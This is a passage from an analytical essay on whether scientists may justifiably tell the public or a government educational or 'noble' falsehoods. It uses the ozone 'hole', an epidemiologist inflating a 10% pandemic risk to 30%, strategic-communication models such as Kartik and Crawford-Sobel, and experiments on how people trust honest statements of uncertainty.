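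Critics worry that masking disagreement will also lead scientists to neglect promising research. Lepoutre answers that scientists can go on arguing among themselves. He accepts that the public loses something when it doesn't know how far they disagree, but thinks the gain can be larger. Whether it is larger depends on the audience. A voter who wonders whether climate change is real may not need to hear about the disagreement, but an engineer deciding the height of a sea wall does, because the wall has to hold in the years when the usual estimate turns out too low.

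### The ozone "hole"

All three mechanisms appear in Lepoutre's account of the ozone layer, which protects the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 scientists reported that the layer had become especially thin above Antarctica, though it had not disappeared there. When Richard Stolarski and his colleagues called the thin area a "hole" in a paper's title, a referee objected and they changed the word to "decrease". Their findings also fitted in a simple graph, which showed a decline over time and did not look like a hole.

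A NASA satellite image seemed to show a hole in the ozone layer because it gave a single colour to each wide band of measurements, which made a gradual thinning look as if it had a sharp edge. People who had never thought about stratospheric chemistry could understand a hole in a shield, partly because they had seen shields fail in science fiction films. Governments responded quickly by speeding up the phase-out of the chemicals responsible. Lepoutre agrees with the historian Sebastian Grevsmuhl that the image of a hole played a key role in teaching the public about a real threat.

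It is hard to know how large that role was, because governments also had the measurements, and we can't observe what they would have done in the 1980s with the graph alone. It is also unclear that anyone set out to deceive. Atmospheric scientists knew that "hole" was a metaphor and often put it in quotation marks, but the metaphor became less obvious as the word spread. Lepoutre acknowledges this, and for his argument he imagines a version in which scientists tell people that there is literally a hole, because people would otherwise not see the danger.

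His argument needs such a case because a falsehood that everyone recognises is not dishonest. He considers schoolteachers, who teach Newton's mechanics although physicists have replaced it, but he rejects the example because teachers often tell their pupils that the theory is false, or plan to tell them later. He relies instead on the mechanisms themselves, which don't require the audience to recognise the falsehood. Someone who believes in a literal hole can still learn from the picture that the ozone is badly depleted, and where.

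She also acquires a false belief, and Lepoutre suggests comparing the two beliefs by how much each helps to explain. Ozone depletion helps to explain a higher risk of skin cancer and a decline in plankton. Whether the depleted area is thin or empty matters much less to those explanations. So the picture gets the central fact right and a peripheral one wrong.

### When Lepoutre would allow one

Lepoutre's permission depends on three sets of conditions:

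1. The speaker can reasonably expect the epistemic benefits of the falsehood to outweigh its epistemic costs. It must really help people to grasp significant features of the matter.
2. Honest methods would not produce the same benefits. If they would, then other things being equal she should use them. He restricts his defence to matters that are pressing and complex, about which the public is uninformed or misinformed, and on which other influential speakers actively spread misunderstanding.
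3. Scientists do not judge by themselves whether the other conditions hold. Mechanisms inside and outside their institutions must hold them accountable.

He adds two restrictions. First, scientists should judge whether a matter is pressing by the audience's values, not their own. A doctor needs to tell a strict vegetarian that a medicine contains gelatin, though another patient might not care. Second, a falsehood that exploits a misconception should not reinforce it. A panel that masks its disagreement may say that consensus is one sign of strong evidence, but not that all good science involves consensus.

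Pamuk would have the panel publish its disagreement and help the public to discuss it. Lepoutre agrees that this would be better if it worked, but doubts that it always can, because even philosophers still argue about what disagreement shows, schools teach children to admire lone dissenters like Galileo, and climate deniers promote every dissenter they can find. Correcting all this takes years. But it is hard to say when a problem that lasts for decades counts as "pressing". Climate scientists have had time to explain a good deal about disagreement since the first IPCC report in 1990, and each panel that decides it has no time leaves the misconception in place for the next.

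### Autonomy, trust and accountability

Lepoutre accepts that non-transparent falsehoods usually deceive people, and he discusses three reasons for thinking this makes them wrong.

One objection to such falsehoods is that they undermine autonomy. Deception can distort the evidence from which people form their beliefs, make it harder for them to pursue their goals, and turn them into tools for someone else's purposes. Lepoutre thinks an educational falsehood does little to obstruct people's goals or use them for someone else's. If hiding disagreement convinces a man that climate change is real, he can act on his own values, whether that leads him to drive less or to support geoengineering. But Lepoutre concedes that the falsehood bypasses the man's own scrutiny of the evidence. He regards this as a real harm that the benefits can outweigh.

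Another objection is that educational falsehoods could damage trust if they were exposed. Lepoutre admits that the hostile media that make these falsehoods seem necessary also make exposure more likely. He replies that people mind deception less when they can accept the reason for it, as with a surprise party, and that honesty about disagreement can damage trust too. He grants that the existing evidence is too coarse to settle whether deception or honesty does more damage. He finds some reassurance in the fact that panels already mask disagreement and trust in science remains quite high. This is weak support, because most people have never heard of the practice, so their current trust is little evidence of how they would react if they discovered it.

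The last reason against letting scientists deceive the public is a lack of accountability. Scientists might misuse the permission, and the public can't easily check claims it doesn't know are false. Lepoutre compares these scientists to politicians who debate a policy in private and don't reveal all their reasons afterwards. Many democratic theorists accept such secrecy if there are safeguards, and even Pamuk would not publish a panel's internal deliberations. Lepoutre suggests making panels more diverse, or appointing a committee of policy advisers or randomly chosen and trained citizens. The committee would compare a panel's public statements with its findings and expose blatant abuses.

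The comparison is imperfect. Voters don't hear the reasons politicians give behind closed doors, but they can read the resulting law and judge it for themselves. A panel that announces a false figure hides the finding voters would need to judge, so the panel would have to judge for them. It would also have to keep the secret. If ten people know the true figure and each independently has a 95% chance of never revealing it, the chance that all ten stay silent is only about 60%.

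### Exaggerated odds of success

In his earlier paper on mobilizing falsehoods, Lepoutre defends some lies meant to make people act. In July 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, praised America's founders as men for whom justice and liberty, not slavery, were "final", though he knew that many of them had owned slaves. Lepoutre thinks Douglass idealised them so that Americans who revered them would feel ashamed of tolerating slavery.

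Lepoutre borrows two tests from the ethics of war. A mobilizing falsehood must be necessary, meaning the speaker couldn't mobilize people as effectively without it, and its moral harm must be proportionate to its benefits. He considers only just causes, and excludes lies that vilify opponents. This harm is easier to justify when the audience shares responsibility for the injustice. Douglass could more easily have justified deceiving former slaveholders than bystanders, and deceiving former slaves, who had already suffered enough, would have been the hardest to justify. People who might die in a pandemic are closer to the victims than to the slaveholders, so frightening them with falsehoods for their own protection would be hard for a scientist to justify.

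In one of Lepoutre's examples, a union organiser exaggerates the chance that a strike will succeed, because workers won't join if they expect to lose. Lepoutre argues that such a lie can serve democracy, since a stronger union can hold employers and legislators to account. He also thinks that public criticism will limit how much the organiser exaggerates, because the organiser knows that opponents can refute a large exaggeration more easily than a small one.

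The strike organiser's falsehood is easier to defend than a false warning about a pandemic, because it can become true if people believe it. Suppose the strike has a 30% chance of success if half the workers join and a 60% chance if all of them do. If the organiser says 60% and all the workers join because they believe him, his figure becomes true. Lepoutre calls falsehoods meant to come true in this way self-effacing, and he thinks they harm autonomy less because the false belief is temporary. Exaggerated warnings of catastrophe tend to become less accurate when people act on them. If an expert correctly believes the chance is 10% but says 30%, and her warning leads to precautions that cut the chance to 5%, her figure goes from three times the real chance to six times.

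Public criticism also restrains the epidemiologist less, because nobody can look up her credence, and if the event has no precedent, her critics can't easily show that 30% is wrong. By contrast, opponents can look up what the founders did about slavery, and workers can ask how earlier strikes turned out.

### From 10% to 30%

A defender of the epidemiologist could say that her 30% figure, like the term "ozone hole", is literally false but that she can use it to teach Parliament that the risk deserves action.

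The two falsehoods distort different things. The ozone picture got the edge of the thin area wrong, which hardly mattered to anyone deciding whether to ban a chemical. The epidemiologist gets the probability wrong, and a committee deciding how much to spend on a pandemic needs the probability more than almost anything else she could tell it. In his 2024 paper, Lepoutre declines to call a falsehood educational in a closely related case, where an organiser plays down the danger of a protest to people who already know that their cause is just. They learn nothing from the lie, and it "worsens, rather than improves, their perception of the risks". Exaggerating a danger worsens people's perception of it just as surely.

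Unlike these protesters, the committee doesn't yet know that it ought to act, so the false figure might still do its beliefs more good than harm. This depends on what it has to decide. If it must either buy a stockpile of fixed size or do nothing, 30% leads it to the right choice. But most budgets also involve deciding how much to spend. Suppose the first £1 billion spent on the stockpile would save £20 billion in a pandemic, the second a further £8 billion, and the third a further £4 billion. At the true probability of 10%, these purchases are worth £2 billion, £0.8 billion and £0.4 billion, so Parliament should make only the first, for an expected gain of £1 billion. At 30%, all three look worthwhile, so Parliament would spend £3 billion on protection worth £3.2 billion and gain only £0.2 billion.

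That is still better than nothing, which is what Parliament would gain if it heard 10% without explanation and ignored it. But Lepoutre's second condition requires comparing the lie with the best honest method, which is to give the true 10% and explain why it justifies the first billion. Bok's reasonable people would ask about the same method. An ordinary sentence can state the truth that her false figure was supposed to convey, so she doesn't need to lie.

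Lepoutre's other circumstances don't help her case much. Pandemic models are complex, but "one in ten" is easy to understand. Because the risk covers five years, she would have time to try again if people first responded badly. Lepoutre also cites a review which found that publicising disagreement among scientists consistently reduces trust, while giving a result as a range or a probability tends not to. So his best reason for masking disagreement doesn't apply to misstating a probability. Her case might be stronger in an outbreak that is already spreading, with well-funded opponents telling people that the danger is a hoax. Even then, she would have to explain why people who believe it is a hoax would take a 30% risk seriously after dismissing a 10% one.

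She also fails the third condition if she acts alone. To meet it, she would have to show her real estimate to a committee that could stop or expose her, and the committee would have to agree that the deception was worthwhile by Parliament's values rather than her own. If the committee included members of Parliament, they would know the estimate she was trying to hide from them.

If the epidemiologist is right that members of Parliament divide every scientist's figure by three, saying 30% could make their beliefs about the probability more accurate. Rebecca Brown and Michael de Barra, whom Lepoutre discusses, call an untrue statement an "altruistic lie" if the speaker expects that her listener won't believe it and that it will lead him to the truth. Lepoutre thinks it plausible that such a lie deceives nobody, since the speaker doesn't mean to cause any false belief. But if members later discover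 what the epidemiologist did, they will go on dividing by three, even when the next scientist honestly says 10%.

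## When a false probability would pay

A consequentialist deciding whether to misstate a probability first needs to calculate when a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a severe pandemic would cost a country £100 billion, and a £2 billion programme of laboratory inspections would halve the chance of it. An epidemiologist puts that chance at 10%, so she expects the inspections to save £5 billion, a net gain of £3 billion. At 4% the expected saving would equal the cost, so the inspections are worth buying at any higher probability.

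The government discounts what scientists say, as Parliament did in the stockpile example, and multiplies every probability they give by 0.3. If she says 10%, it hears 3% and does nothing. If she says 30%, it hears 9% and pays for the inspections. By her estimate, the lie gains £3 billion, provided nobody ever finds out. She could get the same result by saying 14%, which the government would hear as 4.2%, but she would need to know its discount almost exactly. Saying 30% works even if the government multiplies by as little as 0.14.

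### The chance of exposure

Now suppose exposure of the false probability would make the government cancel the programme before spending anything, and then ignore later warnings worth £15 billion. Two honest warnings of 19% would be worth that much, because before the exposure the government would have treated each as 5.7% and still acted, gaining £7.5 billion each time.

If the chance of exposure is *e*, the expected gain from the lie, in billions of pounds, is 3 × (1 − *e*) − 15 × *e*, or 3 − 18*e*. This is positive only if *e* is below 3/18, about 17%. At a 5% chance of exposure, the expected gain is £2.1 billion.

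But other epidemiologists may reason as she does. If each liar has an independent 5% chance of exposure, and one exposure discredits them all, the chance of that is 14% with three liars, 18.5% with four and 64% with twenty. So the lie is worth telling with three liars but not with four. This gives a numerical version of Sidgwick's condition that the liar must have good reason to think others won't do the same. The later lies are also useless, since the government would have acted on the first. The liars could avoid this by agreeing who should lie, but journalists could then find their messages.

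As with the volcano, events would do little to expose her. A pandemic is three times as likely if the true chance was 30% rather than 10%, and a period without one is 0.78 times as likely (70% against 90%). Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would put the chance that 30% was right at 75% after a pandemic and 44% after a period without one. It would take twelve similar risks, each passing without a disaster, to bring the odds against 30% to about 20 to 1. The inspections make her figure even harder to check, because she can say they prevented a pandemic.

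Even those twelve quiet periods would only show that her figure was too high, which could be an honest mistake. To show that she lied, someone would have to find out what she believed at the time, so her chance of exposure depends mainly on what she has written down and whom she has told.

### Whether the government was wrong to discount

The £3 billion also assumes that 10% is the correct figure. If the correct figure is 2%, the inspections save £1 billion and cost £2 billion, so a successful lie loses £1 billion. Ignoring the risk of exposure, the lie pays only if she is more than 25% likely to be right. This matches the 4% threshold, because a 25% chance of 10% and a 75% chance of 2% average out at 4%. The 10% is her independent impression, but the lie has to pay at her all-things-considered credence. If the chance of exposure is 5%, she must be about 45% likely to be right, and if it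 is 10%, about 67%.

She also assumes that the government is wrong to multiply by 0.3, but the correction may be sound. Suppose ten epidemiologists each sincerely give 10% to a different danger. Three are right, and the other seven are mistaken about dangers that have almost no chance of happening. The average probability is then 3%, so 0.3 is the right multiplier for a government that can't tell which experts are right. If all ten say 30%, each believing she is one of the three, the government spends £20 billion on ten programmes. The three useful ones save £15 billion in total, so it loses £5 billion.

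Governments have grounds for suspicion. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recounts the economist Charles Manski's criticism of "incredible certitude" in policy analysis, where exact predictions are routine although they often rest on limited data and unsupported assumptions. One practice he lists is choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion, which he calls conflating science and advocacy. His criticism doesn't establish how much a government should discount an expert's estimate, and multiplying every estimate by 0.3 is crude because it penalizes careful experts along with careless ones. A careful expert's best response is to show her care by publishing her model and her record of past forecasts. Lying makes that harder, because her published model would not give the 30% she claimed.

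### An audience that learns

Suppose the government comes to expect epidemiologists to triple their figures, so it multiplies those figures by 0.1 instead of 0.3. If the epidemiologists triple their figures again and the government adjusts again, it multiplies them by 0.033.

| The government multiplies by | It hears an honest 10% as | To make it hear 9%, she must say | To get the inspections at all, she must say more than |
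|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 30% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 90% | 40% |
| 0.033 | 0.3% | 270% | 120% |

By the third row, no figure an expert could give is high enough to persuade the government. By then the government also discounts what honest colleagues say. If one of them reports a 30% chance of some other danger, the government treats it as 3% and refuses a programme that would have gained £13 billion.

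Economists usually look for the point where such a process settles, an equilibrium in which the speaker chooses the best words given how the listener will interpret them, and the listener interprets them correctly given how the speaker chooses. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies a speaker who wants the listener to think some quantity is higher than it is. Lying has a downside for her, which grows faster as the lie gets bigger. The downside might be a penalty if an audit catches her, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying.

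In the equilibria Kartik describes, almost every speaker exaggerates, yet the listener is not systematically deceived, because he knows how much to discount what they say. The speakers exaggerate anyway because the listener would assume an honest figure was inflated and discount it too. They suffer the drawbacks of lying and on average gain nothing from it. Kartik gives the example of stockbrokers' analysts, who tend to inflate their recommendations of companies that their firm does business with.

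A further problem is that probabilities stop at 100%. Speakers with low estimates exaggerate by different amounts, so the listener can still work out what each of them knows. Speakers with the highest estimates run out of room and end up making the same claims, so the listener first loses the ability to tell a grave danger from a graver one. The less speakers lose by lying, the more of them make the same claims at the top of the scale, and they lose little by misstating a credence.

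The epidemiologist's £3 billion is a gain from the first round, when the government doesn't yet know what she is doing.

### Talk between people with different aims

Kartik built on the model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which lying does not itself make the liar worse off. One person knows a number, another has to act on it, and they want different actions. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in equilibrium, the first person can in effect report only a range that contains the number. The closer the two people's aims are, the more she can convey.

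For example, let the chance of the pandemic be equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 40%, and let the epidemiologist always want the government to act as if it were 5 points higher than it is. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the figure it would like the government to act on. She can't credibly give an exact figure, because she would add 5 points and the government would take them off. She can credibly say "below 10%" or "above 10%", which the government will treat as 5% and 25%, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the true figure is exactly 10%, she wants the government to act on 15%, which is halfway between, so she has no reason to prefer either phrase. Below 10% she prefers the first phrase and above 10% the second, so she has no motive to lie. If she wanted to add 10 points instead of 5, nothing she said would be credible. (Decades later, Kono and Kandori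 (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

A listener learns nothing from a speaker's word alone when the speaker wants the same response whatever she knows. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves this for a model in which every sender, trustworthy or not, wants the receiver to cooperate more, so reassurances carry no information. An epidemiologist is in the same position if the government expects her to demand inspections whatever she finds.

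But in the main example, she and the government both want to keep the country's losses down. In Crawford and Sobel's framework, two people who share a goal can tell each other the truth, and neither has a reason to discount what the other says. So the 0.3 needs another explanation. The government may think that her aims differ from its own or that she is often wrong, or it may be mistaken. Her lie does good only if the government is mistaken. If the government suspects her aims, exposure of the lie will prove it right.

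### Persuading with true reports

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask how far someone can sway a rational listener without saying anything false. In their example, a prosecutor faces a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor may design the investigation but must report its result honestly. He chooses one that incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, which out of 100 defendants is 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge, who knows the design, puts the chance of guilt at 50% for each of them and convicts all 60, whereas a perfectly accurate investigation would have led to 30 convictions.

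The judge ends at 50% credence in guilt for 60 defendants and 0% for the other 40. That averages 30%, where she started, so the prosecutor has not raised her credence on average. If a listener revises her beliefs correctly, her expected credence after hearing the evidence must equal her credence before it, so a speaker can raise it in some cases only by lowering it in others.

The epidemiologist could use the same trick. Say the government thinks there is a 30% chance that a dangerous strain is circulating. The chance of a pandemic is 10% if it is and zero otherwise, so 3% overall. She commissions a test that always sounds the alarm if the strain is there, but also does so in nine out of fourteen cases when it isn't. After an alarm, the government's credence in a pandemic is exactly 4%, just high enough for it to pay for inspections, and alarms come 75% of the time. But inspections at 4%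 gain nothing on average. A perfectly accurate test would lead to inspections only 30% of the time, but they would be worth £3 billion when they happened, for an average gain of £0.9 billion. If she wants what is good for the country and not merely inspections, she should commission the accurate test.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a speaker can't gain more from any other kind of communication, even lying, than from the best honestly reported investigation. This assumes that she and the listener start from the same beliefs and that the listener understands how she communicates. So when they start from the same beliefs, a noble lie can outdo the best honest persuasion only if the listener misunderstands how she communicates.

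### Exaggerated climate damage

A speaker may want to exaggerate even to a government that understands the risk perfectly. Suppose ten countries would share the £100 billion loss equally, and one of them is considering paying the £2 billion for inspections that would protect them all. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10%, it expects to save itself only £0.5 billion, so it refuses and hopes that another country will pay. It would agree only if it thought the chance was above 40%. Economists call this free riding and see it as the main obstacle to climate agreements.

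Hong and Zhao (2014), in *Information Manipulation and Climate Agreements*, model countries deciding whether to join a climate treaty. A worldwide news medium knows more about climate damage than the countries do and may exaggerate it. Hong and Zhao find that exaggeration is useful *ex post*, judged once the facts are settled, because it brings more countries into the treaty and so raises global welfare. *Ex ante*, before anyone knows how bad the damage will be, the effect on membership and welfare is ambiguous, because the countries allow for the exaggeration.

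Suppose, for example, that damage is equally likely to be severe or mild, and the medium always reports that it is severe. The countries learn nothing from the report, so they still put the chance of severe damage at 50%. If they need to be 40% sure of severe damage before they join the treaty, they join even when the damage is mild. If they need to be 60% sure, they never join, even when the damage is severe and an honest report would have persuaded them to.

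The blog Power Line accused the article's authors of "advocating lying about global warming", and Townhall ran the headline "Academics 'Prove' It's Okay To Lie About Climate Change". Mises Wire's *Exaggerating the Damage Caused by Climate Change* quoted the abstract's claim about enhancing global welfare but stopped before the sentence that calls the effect ambiguous. The economist Jayson Lusk made better objections in *Information manipulation a good idea?*. He asked how an exaggerator could know that she would produce the right amount of concern without diverting money from other uses, and how the public would treat the next warning once it learned of the exaggeration.

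Hong and Zhao (2014), in *Media bias and the climate issue*, replied that explaining why some media exaggerate is different from justifying it. They said their critics had left out half the result and had wrongly taken "ex ante" and "ex post" to refer to when countries join the treaty. They are right about what the model proves, and it accounts for lost credibility, which is Lusk's second worry. But they had encouraged the misreading by listing "information manipulation" alongside taxes and quotas as a way to deal with free riding. Lusk quotes this passage from their conclusion, and a reader could fairly take it as a recommendation.

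### Experts whom everyone knows to mean well

In *Communication Failure*, Colo and Pommey (2026) replace the news medium with an expert who wants the greatest total welfare, the kind of person who might tell a noble lie. She knows how much damage pollution will do. The polluters, who could be countries, know only the range of possible damage, and each cares only about its own share. She can tell them anything without penalty, and they can't check what she says.

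Communication often fails entirely. In the simplest version of the result, where all the polluters are alike, the expert can't convey any information if the number of polluters is at least the ratio of the worst possible damage to the mildest. If the worst case is ten times as bad as the mildest, ten polluters are enough to make communication fail. Even in the mildest case, the ten together lose as much as any one of them could lose in the worst case. So whatever the truth is, the expert wants each polluter to be more frightened. The polluters can work this out, so they ignore her.

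None of this requires anyone to have lied. Colo and Pommey believe that climate experts do tell the truth, and that they "speak into the wind" because their audience can see why they might lie. The government's 0.3 could arise in the same way. Sidgwick's benevolent liar has to keep her policy of lying secret, but here the audience infers it from her benevolence.

Caring about accuracy as well as welfare doesn't fully solve the problem. Colo and Pommey show that if the expert gives any weight to welfare, the polluters can't take her exact figures at face value. This gives a consequentialist a reason to want experts who won't misstate a probability however much good it might do, though such experts help only if the public believes they are like this. In a version of their model with two groups of polluters, an expert who sides with the people most exposed to the damage is more easily believed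 than one who weighs everyone equally, because her aims are closer to theirs.

These results hold only if the expert, or a panel that gives a single message, is the only source of information and nobody can verify that information. Colo and Pommey think that climate science was in roughly this position in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They cite other models in which several experts who speak at the same time generally reveal the truth. They also cite one by Alejandro Caparrós and Shiva Vosooghi in which a panel can commit in advance to a rule for disclosing verifiable findings, and full disclosure is then typically the best policy. An expert whom people ignore can therefore respond by making her evidence easier to check, but only if she is telling the truth.

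A good reputation can also make cheap talk credible, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. But reputation can distort advice. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) describes a 2001 model by Stephen Morris in which advisers shade their advice to avoid seeming biased. An epidemiologist who fears looking like an alarmist might say 5% when she believes 10%, and harsher punishment for exaggeration makes this more tempting.

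### The numbers that no model supplies

Most of these models assume a listener who reasons perfectly about the speaker's motives, but real listeners are sometimes more trusting than that and sometimes less. Kartik notes that people in experiments often communicate more than the theory of costless talk predicts. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) mentions studies in which receivers gave messages too little weight, out of caution or general distrust. Lying gains a speaker more when the audience is trusting and is futile when it is distrustful. The epidemiologist can't learn from a theorem which kind of audience she has.

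Her answer also depends heavily on figures that she has to guess. If exposure would cost £60 billion in ignored warnings instead of £15 billion, the lie pays only when the chance of exposure is below 4.8%, so even someone lying alone, with a 5% chance of exposure, should tell the truth. If exposure would cost nothing beyond the cancelled programme, the lie pays unless exposure is certain. Experiments and past cases can narrow these guesses, but until they do, she is choosing the figures when she already wants to say 30%.

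The models also leave out the wrong done to the person deceived. The speaker in Kartik's model may dislike lying, but that only reduces her own utility, and the calculations don't include the listener's interest in making his own decision.

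## Experiments and surveys on how people take the truth

An epidemiologist who tells Parliament the risk is 30% when she believes it is 10% assumes that her audience would misuse the honest figure. Researchers can test such assumptions by giving some people a frank account of a risk and others a more confident or rosier one, then comparing what the groups believe and plan to do. Most of the recent experiments concern official statistics or COVID-19 vaccines. The record from medicine is much longer. For generations, doctors hid cancer diagnoses from patients because they expected the truth to do harm.

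### A number with a range around it

An honest expert rarely has an exact figure. If the epidemiologist says "about 10%, somewhere between 5% and 20%", people may decide that she doesn't know her job, which is what John fears. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested for this reaction in 4,249 people. In one of them, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report.

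Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by a Cohen's *d* of 0.15. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw no range would trust the number more about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the range made no difference. The vague words lowered trust in the number more, with a *d* of 0.55, which raises that 54% to about 65%. They also lowered trust in the source slightly (*d* = 0.21), while the range hardly affected it (*d* = 0.03).

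The same team then ran a test on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers saw one of three versions of an article on unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered a short survey. Including a range had no detectable effect on their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. But the respondents had volunteered and already thought well of the statisticians, so the test may have missed the people most likely to take offence.

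The wording of an uncertain estimate can affect how much people trust it. In another of the online experiments, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Although the range was wide, they trusted the number about as much as when no range was given. Their trust fell when they saw the range without the central figure. So the epidemiologist would do better to say "about 10%, somewhere between 5% and 20%" than only "between 5% and 20%".

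Later studies mostly found the same. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people and found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in its source. But averages can hide disagreement. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

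All these figures describe the present, and statisticians could in principle have counted every unemployed person or tiger. Whether a pandemic will happen within five years is a different kind of unknown. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, reviews experiments that are closer to this case, with mixed results. Morton and colleagues found in 2011 that people were less willing to take environmental action when they saw the probability of extreme weather as a range instead of a single figure. Joslyn and LeClerc found in 2012 that people who knew how uncertain a weather forecast was took more precautions when precautions made sense and fewer when they didn't. The second result is probably the best evidence that ordinary people can use an honest probability, since it concerns what they chose to do as well as whom they trusted. But people have a lifetime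 of practice with daily weather forecasts.

### Honest doubt and inflated doubt

Some honest statements reduce trust. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* describes trials in which people read an estimate of how well eye protection prevents COVID-19. Those told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less than those told it was high quality, and were less inclined to wear eye protection.

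This should worry an epidemiologist whose 10% estimate depends on one contested model, because honesty requires her to admit that. But the participants were sensible to rely less on weak evidence, and if she hides the weakness, Parliament will rely on her figure more than it should. To justify a noble lie, an expert has to show that the public overreacts to an admission of weak evidence, and a fall in trust doesn't show that by itself.

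Experts can also mislead people by exaggerating doubt. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its text on vaccines and autism from saying that there was no link to saying that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to have them, and trusted the health authority less, even without any scandal or exposure. The researchers object that the new text conveyed far more doubt than the evidence supports, not that it was open about uncertainty.

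### Informing people and winning them over

Besides giving a range, an honest adviser presents the case against her own proposal, admits where the evidence is poor and leaves the decision to her audience. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested these practices together in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, by taking real official texts written to persuade and rewriting them to inform.

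Their vaccine experiment, in April 2021, involved British adults under 50 who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. In one group, 977 people read a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service website, which called the vaccines "safe and effective". In the other, 982 read a balanced version with trial results and the frequency of side effects. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated the persuasive text 5.28 for trustworthiness and the balanced one 5.39, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups were equally willing to have the vaccine. The balanced text therefore did no measurable harm, but it was nearly twice as long, and most participants already approved of the vaccines.

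In the other experiment, 1,034 people read about a proposed nuclear power station. They rated the balanced text more trustworthy than the government's persuasive case for building it (4.92 against 4.70, *d* = 0.17) and thought better of its author (*d* = 0.20). But those who read the persuasive text were more in favour of the power station.

This result gives some support to the case for noble lies, because people who read the one-sided text trusted it less but still ended up closer to its conclusion than those who read the balanced text. Kerr and colleagues can't tell which text changed people's opinions of the new plant, because they didn't ask for those opinions beforehand. The persuasive text may have won people over, or the balanced one may have put them off by mentioning drawbacks they hadn't thought of. If those drawbacks are real, a fall in support after people learn about them isn't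 a failure of communication.

In both experiments, the balanced text did best with sceptics. People who already disliked vaccines or nuclear power trusted it more than the persuasive text and mentally argued with it less. Only the strongest supporters of vaccination, about 14% of that sample, trusted the persuasive text slightly more. The epidemiologist wants to persuade the members of Parliament who think the danger is exaggerated, and this evidence suggests they are the people most likely to resent a text that pushes them to agree.

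Neither of the persuasive texts contained a known falsehood, and the participants didn't learn who had written them. The experiments therefore compare candour with ordinary advocacy, and a skilful lie might persuade more people than a government leaflet does.

### When openness lowers acceptance

The best experimental evidence in favor of noble lies comes from Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. They ran experiments on representative samples of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't pick a convenient analysis afterwards. People read one of several descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine. Some descriptions were open about its good features, and some were open about its bad ones, such as being less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine. Others were vague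 and reassuring, with references to "acceptable" side effects.

Being open about the vaccine's bad features could make people less willing to have it, so an official who cares only about how many people get vaccinated this month has a reason to keep quiet. But openness also raised trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to have the vaccine, and it left them with less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. Stedtnitz and colleagues, going over the same results, say the bad news was "barely more damaging" to willingness than the vague text.

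The fall in acceptance may be reasonable, because worse side effects make a vaccine worse and people who hesitate after learning about them may be weighing that drawback. An official who calls their hesitation a mistake has to know that the vaccine is still worth having for them. In a pandemic it often is, and the official then has to choose between more vaccinations now and more trust later. Petersen and colleagues measured acceptance and trust on the same occasion, so we can't tell from their experiments how many future vaccinations the extra trust would bring.

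The official could also tell a precise lie, such as that the vaccine is as safe as a flu vaccine. The results for vague reassurance don't show that this would fail, and it would probably work until somebody published the side effects.

The finding supports lying only by officials who hide a danger so that people will accept something, such as a volcanologist who says 2% to keep a town calm. It doesn't support the epidemiologist who says 30%, because the bad news is her argument for acting. If people react strongly to frank bad news, as they seem to have done here, she has less need to exaggerate it.

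Surveys suggest something similar about vagueness, though less reliably. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that, of 763 people who were hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccines, almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical about vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt that key information was missing. But people are not very good at identifying what caused their own opinions, and someone who never liked vaccines may find it convenient to blame scientists and politicians.

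### What Hyde's paper rests on

Bangor University's 2025 press release *Lying increases trust in science, new study finds* says the study "revealed" that openness about good news raises trust, while openness about bad news, such as conflicts of interest, lowers it. A reader would naturally picture an experiment in which scientists lied to one group and told another the truth.

*Lying increases trust in science* is an argument by Byron Hyde, a philosopher of science, and can't be cited as a measurement of how lying affects trust. Its abstract mentions no experiment, survey or sample. Hyde begins with what he calls the transparency paradox: trust in science requires openness, yet openness about science, medicine and government reduces trust. He tries to resolve it by asking what the institutions are being open about. The abstract does use the word "revealed", as the university does, but to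 describe a point Hyde reaches by drawing a distinction, not from data.

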